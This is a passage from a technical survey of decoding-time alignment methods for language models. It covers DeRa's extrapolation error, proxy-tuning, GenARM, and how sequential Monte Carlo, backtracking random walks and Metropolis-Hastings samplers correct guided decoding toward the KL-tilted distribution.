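$$\frac{\hat\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\lambda w_0}(y \mid x)} = \exp\left\{(\lambda - 1)\left[D_\lambda^{\text{whole}}(x) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_\lambda(x, y_{<t})\right]\right\}$$

where $D_\lambda^{\text{whole}}$ is the divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses and $D_\lambda(x, y_{<t})$ is the divergence between their next-token distributions at one prefix. For $\lambda$ above 1, DeRa gives too little probability to responses that pass through prefixes where the models disagree strongly. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 it gives them too much. At $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ every local normalizer equals 1, so DeRa is exact. At other values it is exact only if the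 sum of local divergences is the same for every response.

The two-branch tree shows how large the error can be. In each row of the table, the aligned model is the exact optimum for the weight in the first column, and DeRa targets the weight in the third column.

| Aligned model's $w_0$ | $\lambda$ | Target $w$ | DeRa: probability of right | Exact: probability of right | DeRa: mean reward | Exact: mean reward |
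|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.478 | 0.835 | 0.476 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.963 | 0.9975 | 0.966 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.581 | 0.496 | 0.115 | 0.112 |

The model aligned at $w = 1$ goes right with probability 0.496, slightly less often than the base model. Extrapolating to $w = 5$ amplifies this difference, so DeRa goes left with probability 0.52, whereas the exact policy goes right with probability 0.835. All responses on the left have the same reward, so the base and aligned models have the same distribution over completions after going left, and the normalizer there is 1. After going right, they give the rare good completion different probabilities. The Rényi divergence of order 5 is 0.43 nats, so the normalizer is $e^{4 \times 0.43}$, or about 5.5. DeRa understates the odds of going right by that factor.

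Extrapolating from $w = 5$ to $w = 10$ works better, even though DeRa understates the odds by a larger factor (15.7). The model aligned at $w = 5$ already goes right most of the time, so extrapolation moves it in the correct direction. In the last row, DeRa interpolates between the base and aligned models. It goes right too often, but this barely changes the mean reward.

### Comparisons with retrained models

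In 2024, Liu, Guo and colleagues tested DeRa by training a new model for each KL coefficient and comparing it with DeRa's approximation. Their first reward was 0 for summaries with a length of 40 to 50 and −1 for all others. They trained a small T5 language model with $\beta = 0.1$. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths.

The main test used summaries of Reddit posts, a larger T5 model and a reward learned from human preferences. The aligned model again had $\beta = 0.1$, and $\lambda$ ranged from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to KL coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. A PaLM 2 model compared summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates against the base model generally agreed with those of the retrained models, even at $\lambda$ above 1. Both sets of results indicated that a coefficient below 0.1 would give better summaries. Liu, Guo and colleagues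 therefore recommend using DeRa to find a promising coefficient before retraining, since the search needs little compute.

The researchers also checked how often each model gave the higher average log-probability per token to the summary people had preferred in a pair. DeRa and the retrained models had similar accuracy at small $\lambda$, but the approximation got worse as $\lambda$ rose above 1.

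With larger chat models, high values of $\lambda$ produced incoherent text. At $\lambda = 10$, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model refused to help make a fake credit card, but ran words together in its refusal. A PaLM 2 model was trained to rewrite lists of arguments without adding anything. It did this well at $\lambda = 2$, but at $\lambda = 5$ it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

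### Follow-ups in 2025

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) obtained both sets of logits from one model. They copied the model's first layer, inserted the copy before the original layers and trained only the copy, using DPO. At decoding time, the input runs through the network with and without the extra layer, and the decoder mixes the resulting logits. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over reference answers, and MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10.

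| $\lambda$ | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.01 | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 7.53 | 77.8% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 6.70 | 72.7% |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 5.94 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 5.58 | 65.5% |

The mixing parameter controls the strength of alignment, but its best value depends on the task. As the parameter increases, the math score falls steadily, while the Arena-Hard score peaks at a value higher than the one that reproduces the trained model.

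Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, train a single model to reproduce DeRa's next-token probabilities, which avoids running two models during decoding. Their base model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and their aligned model was a version that further training had made more accurate and less wordy. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy was 30.0% for the base model, 37.5% for the aligned model, 41.3% at $\lambda = 1.5$ and 29.6% at $\lambda = 10$. The gain over the aligned model at $\lambda = 1.5$ is 9 more correct answers out of 240. Average answer length kept falling as $\lambda$ increased, from 12,602 tokens for the base model to 6,004 at $\lambda = 10$.

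They also ran DeRa at $\lambda = 2$. It raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 45.5% for a fully trained DPO model to 58.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 15.6% to 9.9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. These results show that extrapolation can be useful, but neither follow-up retrained models at $\beta_0/\lambda$ to test whether it reproduces the effect of a smaller KL coefficient.

### Why the agreement was good

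Large local normalizers cause no error in DeRa if they are equally large for every response. In the earlier example of 20 independent tokens and a reward that counts one word, the aligned model makes that word more likely by the same amount at every position. The Rényi divergence is therefore the same at every prefix, and DeRa is exact at every $\lambda$. A reward for tone or style that builds up evenly through a text is closer to this case than to the tree, where everything depends on one early choice. The T5 models wrote short summaries of similar length, which probably also limited how much the normalizers differed between responses.

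The error is also small near $\lambda = 1$. Expanding the formula for DeRa's error around that point gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\lambda w_0}) \approx \frac{(\lambda-1)^2}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}_t\right]$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence of the aligned model from the base model at the $t$-th prefix, and the variance is over the aligned model's responses. If the summed divergence has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, DeRa at $\lambda = 1.2$ is only about 0.005 nats from the exact policy. The approximation says little about large $\lambda$, because the Rényi divergence can grow quickly with its order. On the right branch of the tree, the model aligned at $w = 1$ has a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats from the base model, but a Rényi divergence of order 5 ten times as large.

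The test was also easy to pass. A win rate reduces each pair of summaries to a single preference, so two models with quite different distributions can have equal win rates. The retrained models were not exact optima either. Their agreement with DeRa supports using DeRa to search for a coefficient, but it doesn't establish that DeRa samples from the policy for $\beta_0/\lambda$.

Amplified noise in very small probabilities is another likely cause of the incoherent text at high $\lambda$. Suppose the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million and the aligned model gives it 20 in a million, while both give a sensible token 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$ the nonsensical token is negligible. At $\lambda = 5$ the ratio of 20 between the two models' probabilities is raised to the fifth power, giving 3.2 million, and the nonsensical token becomes 6.4 times as likely as the sensible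 one. Training does little to make a model get such tiny probabilities right, so the ratio may be mostly noise. An exact geometric mixture of the same two models would amplify the noise too.

### Taking the log-ratio from smaller models

The log-ratio doesn't have to come from the model that the developer wants to steer. In emulated fine-tuning, Mitchell and colleagues take it from a small model before and after fine-tuning and add it to the log-probabilities of a large base model:

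$$\hat\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{large}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) use the same formula and call it proxy-tuning. Their mixing parameter is 1, the value at which DeRa is exact, but here the normalizer generally differs from 1 because the two base models differ. Mitchell and colleagues describe the formula as an approximation to the whole-response version.

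The small pair's soft values average over the small base model's completions. Suppose a small pair in the tree is tuned exactly for $w = 5$, and the large base model finds the good completion on the right branch 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the small base model. The exact policy for the large model takes the right branch with probability 0.949. Emulated fine-tuning copies the small pair's log-ratio at the first token and takes the right branch with probability 0.835, as if the large model were no better than the small one at finishing the task.

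The method transfers some skills much better than others. Liu, Han and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. Across five measures, the steered model closed 88% of the gap to the 70-billion-parameter chat model on average. Its win rate on general instructions rose from 3.7% to 88.0%, close to the chat model's 90.4%. Its accuracy on grade-school math rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, but the chat model reached 51.8%. The steered model answered truthfully 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model.

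Both methods need models with the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting every model's predictions to bytes, and uses a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair to steer Llama 3.1 8B. The steered model did better than either the Llama base model or the small tuned model. Switching from tokens to bytes changes where the decoder normalizes, so the same models and the same $\lambda$ can give a different distribution over texts. An exact geometric mixture would be the same for tokens and bytes.

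The KL coefficient is easy to count twice in these formulas. The log-ratio already contains a factor of $1/\beta_0$, where $\beta_0$ is the coefficient used in training, so its multiplier should be $\beta_0/\beta$ for a desired coefficient $\beta$. *Drift* (2025) multiplies the small models' logit difference by $1/\beta$. If its $\beta$ is also the training coefficient, the effective coefficient is $\beta^2$, or 0.01 for $\beta = 0.1$.

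### Reward models that are themselves language models

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use a single extra model. Their autoregressive reward model is a language model $\pi_r$, and the reward of a response is its log-probability, $\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Training on human preferences raises the log-probabilities of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The decoder then samples from

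$$\hat\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w}$$

The method needs one pass through each model per token. *PARM* and *UniARM*, two later methods for balancing several preferences, keep the same form of reward.

Xu and colleagues prove that a log-probability can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof sets $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so it covers whole responses but doesn't show that GenARM, their token-by-token decoder, samples the right policy. GenARM does so only if the product of the local normalizers $\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\pi_r(v)^w$ is the same for every response. Each normalizer is 1 at $w = 0$, but at $w = 1$ it is the probability that the two models, sampling independently, choose the same token, which varies from prefix to prefix. In general, GenARM is therefore exact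 only at $w = 0$.

The error arises because the next-token probabilities of $\pi_r$ weight every continuation equally when summing $e^r$, while the soft value weights each by its probability under the base model. Suppose the tree has one response on the left and two on the right. To target $\beta = 0.2$, let $\pi_r$ be proportional to $e^{5r}$ and decode with a weight of 1. The reward model gives the right branch a probability of 0.989, and so does the decoder, since the base model gives the two branches equal probability. The exact probability is 0.835. The reward model counts the good completion in full, although the base model generates it only 5% of the time after going right.

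The nominal weight also doesn't reflect the scale of the reward. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues fit the probability of a preference to $\sigma(0.05\,d)$, where $d$ is the difference between two responses' log-probabilities under the reward model $\pi_r$. They then decode with a weight of 1 on $\log \pi_r$. A standard reward model trained on the same preferences would learn $0.05 \log \pi_r$ as its reward, and in those units the weight is 20 and the KL coefficient is 0.05.

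GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses 48% of the time and a DPO model's 45% of the time, with ties in the rest. Against ARGS, GenARM won 65% of comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter reward model recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO training gave a 70-billion-parameter model. These results show that the score is useful, but they don't test whether the decoder reaches the intended KL coefficient.

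Part of the effect may come from sharpening the base model's distribution. If $\pi_r$ were an untrained copy of the base model, a weight of 1 would square every token probability, the same as lowering the temperature to 0.5. DeRa's log-ratio would then be zero, leaving the base model unchanged.

Kim and colleagues train Universal Reasoner through the combined model. It uses the same decoding formula and is exact at a weight of 1 if training reaches the optimum. At any other weight, the decoder is equivalent to DeRa. The combined model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\pi_r$ at each prefix, so $\pi_r$ is proportional to the combined model's probabilities divided by the base model's. Raising $\pi_r$ to the power $\lambda$ therefore mixes the logits of the base and combined models as DeRa does, so Universal Reasoner is generally exact only at weights of 0 and 1.

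In the experiments, however, Kim and colleagues set the KL penalty in training to zero, so a weight of 1 does not correspond to any particular $\beta$. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model averaged 33.7% accuracy on five math benchmarks. Adding an untrained small model raised this to 35.2%, and training the small model raised it to 42.7%. Training the whole 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning gave 40.3%.

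Those figures are for sampling at a temperature of 0.6, where sharpening helps. A fully trained Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.1% to 77.3% when it always took the most probable token, nearly matching Universal Reasoner's 77.5% with sampling. On MATH, Universal Reasoner still led without sampling, 49.2% to 42.4%, so sharpening doesn't explain the whole gain.

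## How score errors accumulate and how the exact distribution can be recovered

In practice, every prefix score differs somewhat from the soft value. Under the guided-decoding rule, a score that is too high by $d$ multiplies the token's odds relative to the other candidates by $e^{wd}$. An error of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 1.05 at $w = 1$, 1.65 at $w = 10$ and 12 at $w = 50$. The same scoring error therefore distorts the odds more at a higher weight, and this can happen at every token.

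### Small errors over many tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this accumulation with a base model that generates *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at every position. The target is the base model conditioned on never generating *c*, so *a* and *b* should each have probability 1/2. The scorer correctly assigns *c* no chance of success but overstates the chance of success by a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ whenever the latest token is *a*. The decoder then selects *a* with probability $(1+\epsilon)/(2+\epsilon)$, which is 0.524 for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

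Over a response of $T$ tokens, the expected number of a's is too high by about $\epsilon T/4$, while its standard deviation grows only as $\sqrt{T}/2$, so the bias is easier to detect in longer responses. The paper measures the bias by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. This distance grows at least in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$ until it nears its maximum of 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is about 0.19 at 100 tokens, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000.

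The next table shows how the weight affects a 1,000-token response. The score, in units of reward, is 0.01 too high after every a, so $1 + \epsilon = e^{0.01w}$. The target is the same in every row because conditioning on success does not depend on $w$.

| $w$ | Odds of a against b | Probability of a | Total variation distance | KL from target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.503 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
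| 10 | 1.11 | 0.525 | 0.57 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 0.550 | 0.89 | 4.98 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 0.622 | >0.99 | 30.3 |

Doubling the weight from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the divergence. In general, if the score is never wrong by more than $d$, Hoeffding's lemma limits the decoder's KL divergence from the tilted distribution to $T(wd)^2/2$. The shortfall in the KL-penalized objective is $\beta = 1/w$ times the divergence, so it is at most $Twd^2/2$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove another bound on the shortfall, $2Td$, which is smaller when $wd$ is above 4. At very large weights, the decoder can therefore be very far from its target distribution while losing at most $2d$ of the objective per token.

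They also adapt the example to the KL-penalized objective, giving a reward of 1 to responses without a c. They state that for errors below $\beta$ the shortfall grows at least in proportion to $d$, but their proof leaves out the negative terms of the KL divergence. With those terms included, the loss per token for small errors is of order $wd^2$, as in the Hoeffding bound.

### A score that arrives one token late

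In another example from the same paper, the base model writes each token as 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and $\beta = 1/T$. The tilted distribution writes a 1 with probability $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$. The scorer returns the correct soft value of the prefix without its latest token. All candidates for the next token therefore get the same score, which the local normalizer cancels, so the decoder reproduces the base model.

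The base model diverges from the tilted distribution by $\ln\frac{1+e}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = 0.12$ nats per token, or 12 nats over 100 tokens. Because $\beta = 1/T$, the base model's objective is 0.50 at every length, compared with 0.62 for the tilted distribution. Yet the scorer's value of $e^{ws}$ is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9.

The reward model that Rashid and colleagues constructed gives zero to every unfinished response, which is an extreme case of a delayed score. Milder delays are probably common, because a complete sentence or reasoning step is easier to judge than half of one. A delayed score is still useful, since the scores at the next position show whether the previous token was a good choice, but by then ordinary guided decoding has already committed to that token.

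### Why consistent scores do not compound errors

In the three-token example, the scorer's errors at successive positions are inconsistent. After an a, it overestimates the chance of success by 10%, but its estimates for the prefixes one token longer are only 5% too high on average. The decoder adds a new preference for a at every position, and nothing offsets the earlier ones.

A consistent score is the exact soft value for some other reward $\hat r$, so each response's probability differs from the target only by the factor

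$$\frac{\pi_s(y \mid x)}{\pi_w(y \mid x)} = e^{w[\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)]}\, \frac{Z_w(x)}{\hat Z_w(x)}$$

where $\hat Z_w$ is the normalizer for $\hat r$. If $\hat r$ is within $d$ of the true reward on every response, each part of the product lies between $e^{-wd}$ and $e^{wd}$. The total error is at most a factor of $e^{2wd}$, whether the response has 10 tokens or 10,000.

The biased decoder in the three-token example is also an exact sampler for a reward that includes a bonus of $\ln(1.1)/w$ for each token a. Over 1,000 tokens, these bonuses can add up to 1,000 times the scorer's error at any single prefix. If a consistent scorer produced the same decoder, its scores would have to include these accumulated errors, so it would not appear accurate.

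The log-ratio of a trained model to its base model is consistent by construction. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is why other researchers found such implicit scores more effective for token-level guidance than separately trained value networks. The advantage applies at the weight that reproduces the trained model, but at other weights the mixing errors described for DeRa return.

### Weighting complete guided responses

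A developer can correct an inconsistent score without retraining it. If the score equals the true reward on finished responses, the tilted probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the guided decoder times

$$W(x, y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} G(x, y_{<t})$$

where the factors $G$ are those of the exactness test. Importance weighting draws many guided responses, records $W$ for each one, and then picks a response with probability proportional to $W$. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the tilted distribution.

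In the two-branch tree at $w = 5$, the decoder that scores every unfinished response 0 has weights of 1.65 on the left branch and 8.37 on the right. Picking in proportion to these weights raises the probability of the right branch from 0.5 to $8.37/(1.65 + 8.37) = 0.835$, its value under the exact distribution.

The method needs the local normalizer at every step, so the decoder has to score the whole vocabulary. A decoder that considers only the 20 most probable tokens never produces responses containing the others, and weighting cannot recover those responses.

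The main difficulty is that a few responses with large weights $W$ can dominate the sample. The effective sample size, $(\sum W)^2 / \sum W^2$, estimates how many equally weighted draws would be as informative. In the three-token example with 1,000 tokens and a score error of 0.01, matching one exact draw takes about 12 guided responses at $w = 10$ and about 22,000 at $w = 20$. For small $wd$, the number of responses needed grows as $e^{T(wd)^2/4}$, which is exponential in both the length and the square of the guidance weight.

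### Resampling during generation

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the corrections during generation instead of at the end. It keeps $N$ partial responses, called particles. At each step, it extends every particle by one token, computes a correction weight for each, and draws $N$ particles with replacement in proportion to the weights. Copies of high-weight particles tend to replace low-weight ones.

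The correction weight is $G$ when the guided decoder proposes the tokens and $e^{w \Delta s}$ when the base model does, where $\Delta s$ is the change in the score. Zhu and Lu (2026) point out in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that ordinary guided decoding is the case with guided proposals and a single particle.

Resampling corrects the error caused by the delayed score, but one step late. When tokens are sampled from the base model, a particle that has just added a 1 gets a weight of 1.46 at the next step, and one that has just added a 0 gets 0.54. With many particles, resampling then raises the proportion of 1s from 50% to the correct 73%.

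Zhao and colleagues (2024) developed a version for language models called twisted sequential Monte Carlo, in which the "twist" corresponds to $e^{ws}$. Zhu and Lu describe training as bringing the prefix distribution implied by the scores close to the tilted one at every length. Loula and colleagues (2025) applied the method to syntactic and semantic constraints. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that looks ahead by one token.

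Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give a guarantee for base-model proposals. The total variation distance from the target is at most

$$T \sqrt{\frac{C\,(1 + D)}{N}}$$

$C$ is the largest factor by which the target raises any next-token probability above the base model's. $D$ is the largest chi-squared divergence, over all prefix lengths, between the exact distribution over prefixes and the one implied by the scores, and is zero when the scores are exact. The number of particles sufficient for a fixed accuracy therefore grows with the square of the length, whereas the computation needed to weight complete responses can grow exponentially.

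Both constants depend on $w$. If the score is within $d$ of the soft value, $1 + D$ is at most $e^{2wd}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ is at most $e^w$, and it also can't exceed one over the smallest base probability of any token the target uses. In the three-token example with 1,000 tokens and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound requires about 150 million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1.

Part of that computation is needed because the base model proposes the tokens. Golowich and colleagues prove that even with a perfect score, the number of particles in this version must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, although a single response from the guided decoder would be exact. They instead extend a randomly chosen particle by a base-model token and keep the result with probability proportional to $e^{w\Delta s}$, repeating until $N$ particles survive. With a perfect score, one particle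 is then enough. With a score that is wrong by a constant factor, they prove that any particle method that doesn't look ahead needs a number of particles that grows with response length at least as fast as $\log T / \log\log T$.

The experiments test the theory on prompt switching, where the base model and the target are the same language model given different prompts, so both sets of next-token probabilities are available. When the scores were exact, the sampling error rose with a KL-based measure of how much the target changes the base model's next-token probabilities. The error also rose as the scores became less accurate while those probabilities were held fixed. Both results agree with the bound.

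### Random backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues correct a single response by letting the decoder delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, treats the prefixes as a tree and walks on it at random. From a prefix $y_{\le t}$, the walk can return to the prefix one token shorter or add any token $v$, with probabilities proportional to

$$\text{delete the last token: } e^{w s(x, y_{\le t})}, \qquad \text{add } v\text{: } \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{\le t})\, e^{w s(x, y_{\le t}, v)}$$

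From the empty response it can only add a token, and from a finished one it can only delete. (In the version used for the proofs, the walk also stays where it is half the time.)

The terms for adding a token sum to $e^{ws(x, y_{\le t})}\,G(x, y_{\le t})$, so the probability of deleting is $1/(1 + G)$. With an exact score, $G$ is 1 and the walk is equally likely to add or delete a token. If the current prefix was overrated, judging by the next scores, $G$ falls below 1 and deletion becomes more likely. In the delayed example, partway through a response, the walk deletes the latest token 65% of the time if it is a 0 and 41% of the time if it is a 1.

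In the long run, the walk crosses each link between a prefix and a one-token extension equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the extension's base probability times its $e^{ws}$. A finished response has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{w r(x,y)}$, which matches the tilted distribution. Errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes change how long the walk takes, but not how often it visits one finished response relative to another.

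Theorem 4.1 makes this precise for scores whose $e^{ws}$ is within a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ of the exact value at every prefix and exact on finished responses. Suppose the walk runs for a number of steps proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

$$T^2 (1 + \epsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)$$

The walk then ends at a finished response with probability at least $1/(8(1+\epsilon)T)$, and given that it does, the distribution of the response is within $\delta$ of the target in total variation. If the walk ends elsewhere, the sampler has to start again, which brings the total to about $T^3$ steps. Changing the walk so that it stays longer at finished responses reduces this to about $T^2$ steps. For 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a million steps, compared with 1,000 for guided decoding.

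With a score error of $d$, the factor $(1+\epsilon)^4$ is $e^{4wd}$. For $d = 0.05$, it is 7.4 at $w = 10$ and 55 at $w = 20$. A larger weight therefore requires more computation, but VGB can still reach any desired accuracy.

Learned scores rarely satisfy an error limit at every prefix. Theorem 4.2 requires only that the ratio of the learned $e^{ws}$ to the exact one, and the inverse of that ratio, each average at most $1 + \epsilon$ over prefixes drawn from the target. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because VGB may undersample a typical response by a factor proportional to the length, and the number of steps grows as $T^5$.

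A small mean squared error in the score does not guarantee accurate sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where the root-mean-square error is only about $\beta$ under both the base model and the target, but no algorithm that relies on the scores without access to the true reward can sample well. On outputs that hold at least a quarter of the target's probability, any such algorithm assigns too little probability by a factor exponential in the length. Rare large errors cause the failure, because an error $d$ affects the probabilities through $e^{wd}$ but the mean squared error only through $d^2$. Ordinary regression therefore does not by itself provide the accuracy the theory needs.

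In experiments, they stopped the walk at its first finished response, which saves time but loses the guarantee. They first used the three-token task with trained scorers. Responses were 5 to 10 tokens long, short enough to measure the KL divergence from the target directly. VGB had a lower divergence than guided decoding, and the gap widened as responses got longer.

In another synthetic task, useful scores came late because, to judge some choices in time, the scorer had to learn the parity of several earlier tokens, which is hard for neural networks. Once the scorer had learned the easier positions, VGB found successful responses faster than guided decoding, and its advantage grew with length.

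The gains on ordinary language tasks were smaller. When the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for guided decoding, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were similar in the types of test data and the number of distinct tests they produced.

For the task of writing a 32-token English sentence without the letter "e", VGB used a score that required no training. The score depended only on whether an "e" had appeared and on a fixed guess at the probability that each further token would avoid one. This guess cancels out in guided decoding but determines how often VGB backtracks. Over a broad range of guesses, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from guided decoding.

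### Rejection sampling and Markov chains

Rejection sampling can turn guided responses into exact draws from the tilted distribution. It accepts each guided response with probability $W(x,y)/W_{\max}$, where $W_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the weight over all responses. In the three-token example with 1,000-token responses, $w = 10$ and $d = 0.01$, the bound has to cover a response of all b's, which the guided decoder produces about $10^{22}$ times too rarely. The sampler would therefore need about $10^{22}$ guided responses for each one it accepted. If it sampled from the base model instead, it would need $10^{176}$ responses for each one it accepted.

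For short tasks, rejection sampling from the base model can still be practical. With rewards between 0 and 1, it takes at most $e^w$ draws on average, or about 22,000 at $w = 10$. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the average levels off at $1/p$ as the weight grows, where $p$ is the base model's success rate. At a success rate of 5%, the average is at most 20 draws at any weight.

Golowich and colleagues combine rejection with sequential Monte Carlo by accepting or discarding the output of a whole run. The error then falls exponentially with the number of particles $N$, instead of as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the scores must be within a known factor of the exact values at every prefix.

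A Metropolis–Hastings sampler needs no upper bound. It keeps one current response $y$, draws a new guided response $y'$, and replaces $y$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{W(x,y')}{W(x,y)}\right)$$

In the tree at $w = 5$, with a score of 0 until the end, the sampler always accepts a proposed move from left to right, and accepts one from right to left with probability $1.65/8.37 = 0.197$. In the long run it spends $1/(1 + 0.197) = 83.5\%$ of its time on the right, which is the correct share. If the weights vary widely, the sampler can stay at one response with a large weight for a very long time.

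Computing $W$ normally requires a score for every candidate. Zhu and Lu avoid this by sampling a pool of candidates at each step and estimating the normalizer from their scores. The acceptance rule uses the same estimates, and they prove that the sampler still has the right long-run distribution. This extends the method to cases where each step adds a whole sentence and scoring every possible sentence is impossible.

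They also compare the cost of reaching a total variation distance of $\delta$. Their assumptions are that every $G$ is within about $1/T$ of 1, and that no single step changes $e^{ws}$ by more than a factor of $L$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the costs are:

| Method | Cost | Cost of greater accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo with base-model proposals | $L^6 T^2/\delta$ | Halving $\delta$ doubles the cost |
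| Metropolis–Hastings with guided proposals | $L T^3 \log(1/\delta)$ | Halving $\delta$ adds a fixed amount |
| VGB | $L T^3 \log(1/\delta)$ | Halving $\delta$ adds a fixed amount |

If one step can change the score by up to 0.1, then $L = e^{0.1w}$. Doubling the weight from 10 to 20 raises $L$ from 2.7 to 7.4 and $L^6$ from about 400 to 163,000. These figures are upper limits, so they don't show that sequential Monte Carlo is slower in practice. The limit proved by Golowich and colleagues depends much less on how far a single step can change the score.

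Zhu and Lu also prove that if $G$ can differ from 1 by a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ at every step, any sampler takes at least about $(1+\epsilon)^{2T/3}$ operations in the worst case. For $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 1,000 tokens, that is more than $10^{14}$ operations. This is consistent with the guarantee for VGB, which assumes that the total error stays within a fixed factor at every prefix. Inconsistencies of 5% per step can break that assumption, because they can compound until $e^{ws}$ is wrong by a factor of $10^{21}$ at early prefixes, leaving almost no information to guide the sampler.

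### Results on reasoning and code

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues combine resampling with Metropolis–Hastings steps. When resampling duplicates a particle with a low reward, the method rewrites the particle's last few blocks of text. It compares the old and new versions by sampling continuations of each, so it needs no trained soft value. With Qwen2.5-7B it reached 87.8% on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 78.4% on MATH500, outperforming a model trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

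Those accuracies don't measure how closely the method samples its target. The resampling and rewriting steps have different target distributions, so the output need not follow either. Both distributions also sharpen the base model's probabilities, which may explain part of the gain.

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared sampling methods at equal computation, using a 7-billion-parameter model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The reward was the model's own confidence. Sequential Monte Carlo averaged 57.5 on a set of math and coding tests, versus 55.5 for best-of-n, 53.9 for a Markov chain that rewrote blocks at random, and 53.2 for ordinary sampling.

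In tests on MATH500, Golowich and colleagues ran each method 100 times per problem. Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles was more accurate than best-of-32 on most problems. But scorers whose implied distributions were further from the exact ones often gave higher accuracy, so closeness to the target distribution did not predict accuracy on these problems.

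## Reward gained against divergence as the weight grows

No decoder can achieve a higher expected reward than the tilted distribution at the same KL divergence from the base model. As the guidance weight $w$ increases, the tilted distribution's expected reward and divergence both increase, tracing the reward-KL curve. The curve's shape depends only on how rewards are distributed among the base model's responses.

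### Reward, variance and divergence from one function

For a single prompt, let $L$ be the log of the normalizer of the tilted distribution:

$$L(w) = \log Z_w(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{w\, r(x,y)}\right]$$

Statisticians call this the cumulant generating function of the reward. Its first derivative is the mean reward under the tilted distribution, and its second derivative is the variance of the reward:

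$$L'(w) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r\, e^{w r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{w r}]} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r], \qquad L''(w) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(r)$$

A variance is never negative, so the mean reward never falls as $w$ grows. The log-ratio of tilted to base probability for a response is $w\,r - L(w)$, and averaging it over tilted responses gives the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = w L'(w) - L(w)$$

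The derivative of the divergence with respect to $w$ is $w L''(w)$. Dividing the growth of the reward by the growth of the divergence gives the slope of the curve:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r]}{d\,\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{L''(w)}{w L''(w)} = \frac{1}{w} = \beta$$

At $w = 10$, a further 0.01 nats of divergence adds about 0.001 to the expected reward. This rate falls as the weight rises, so each nat adds less reward than the one before, for any reward function and base model.

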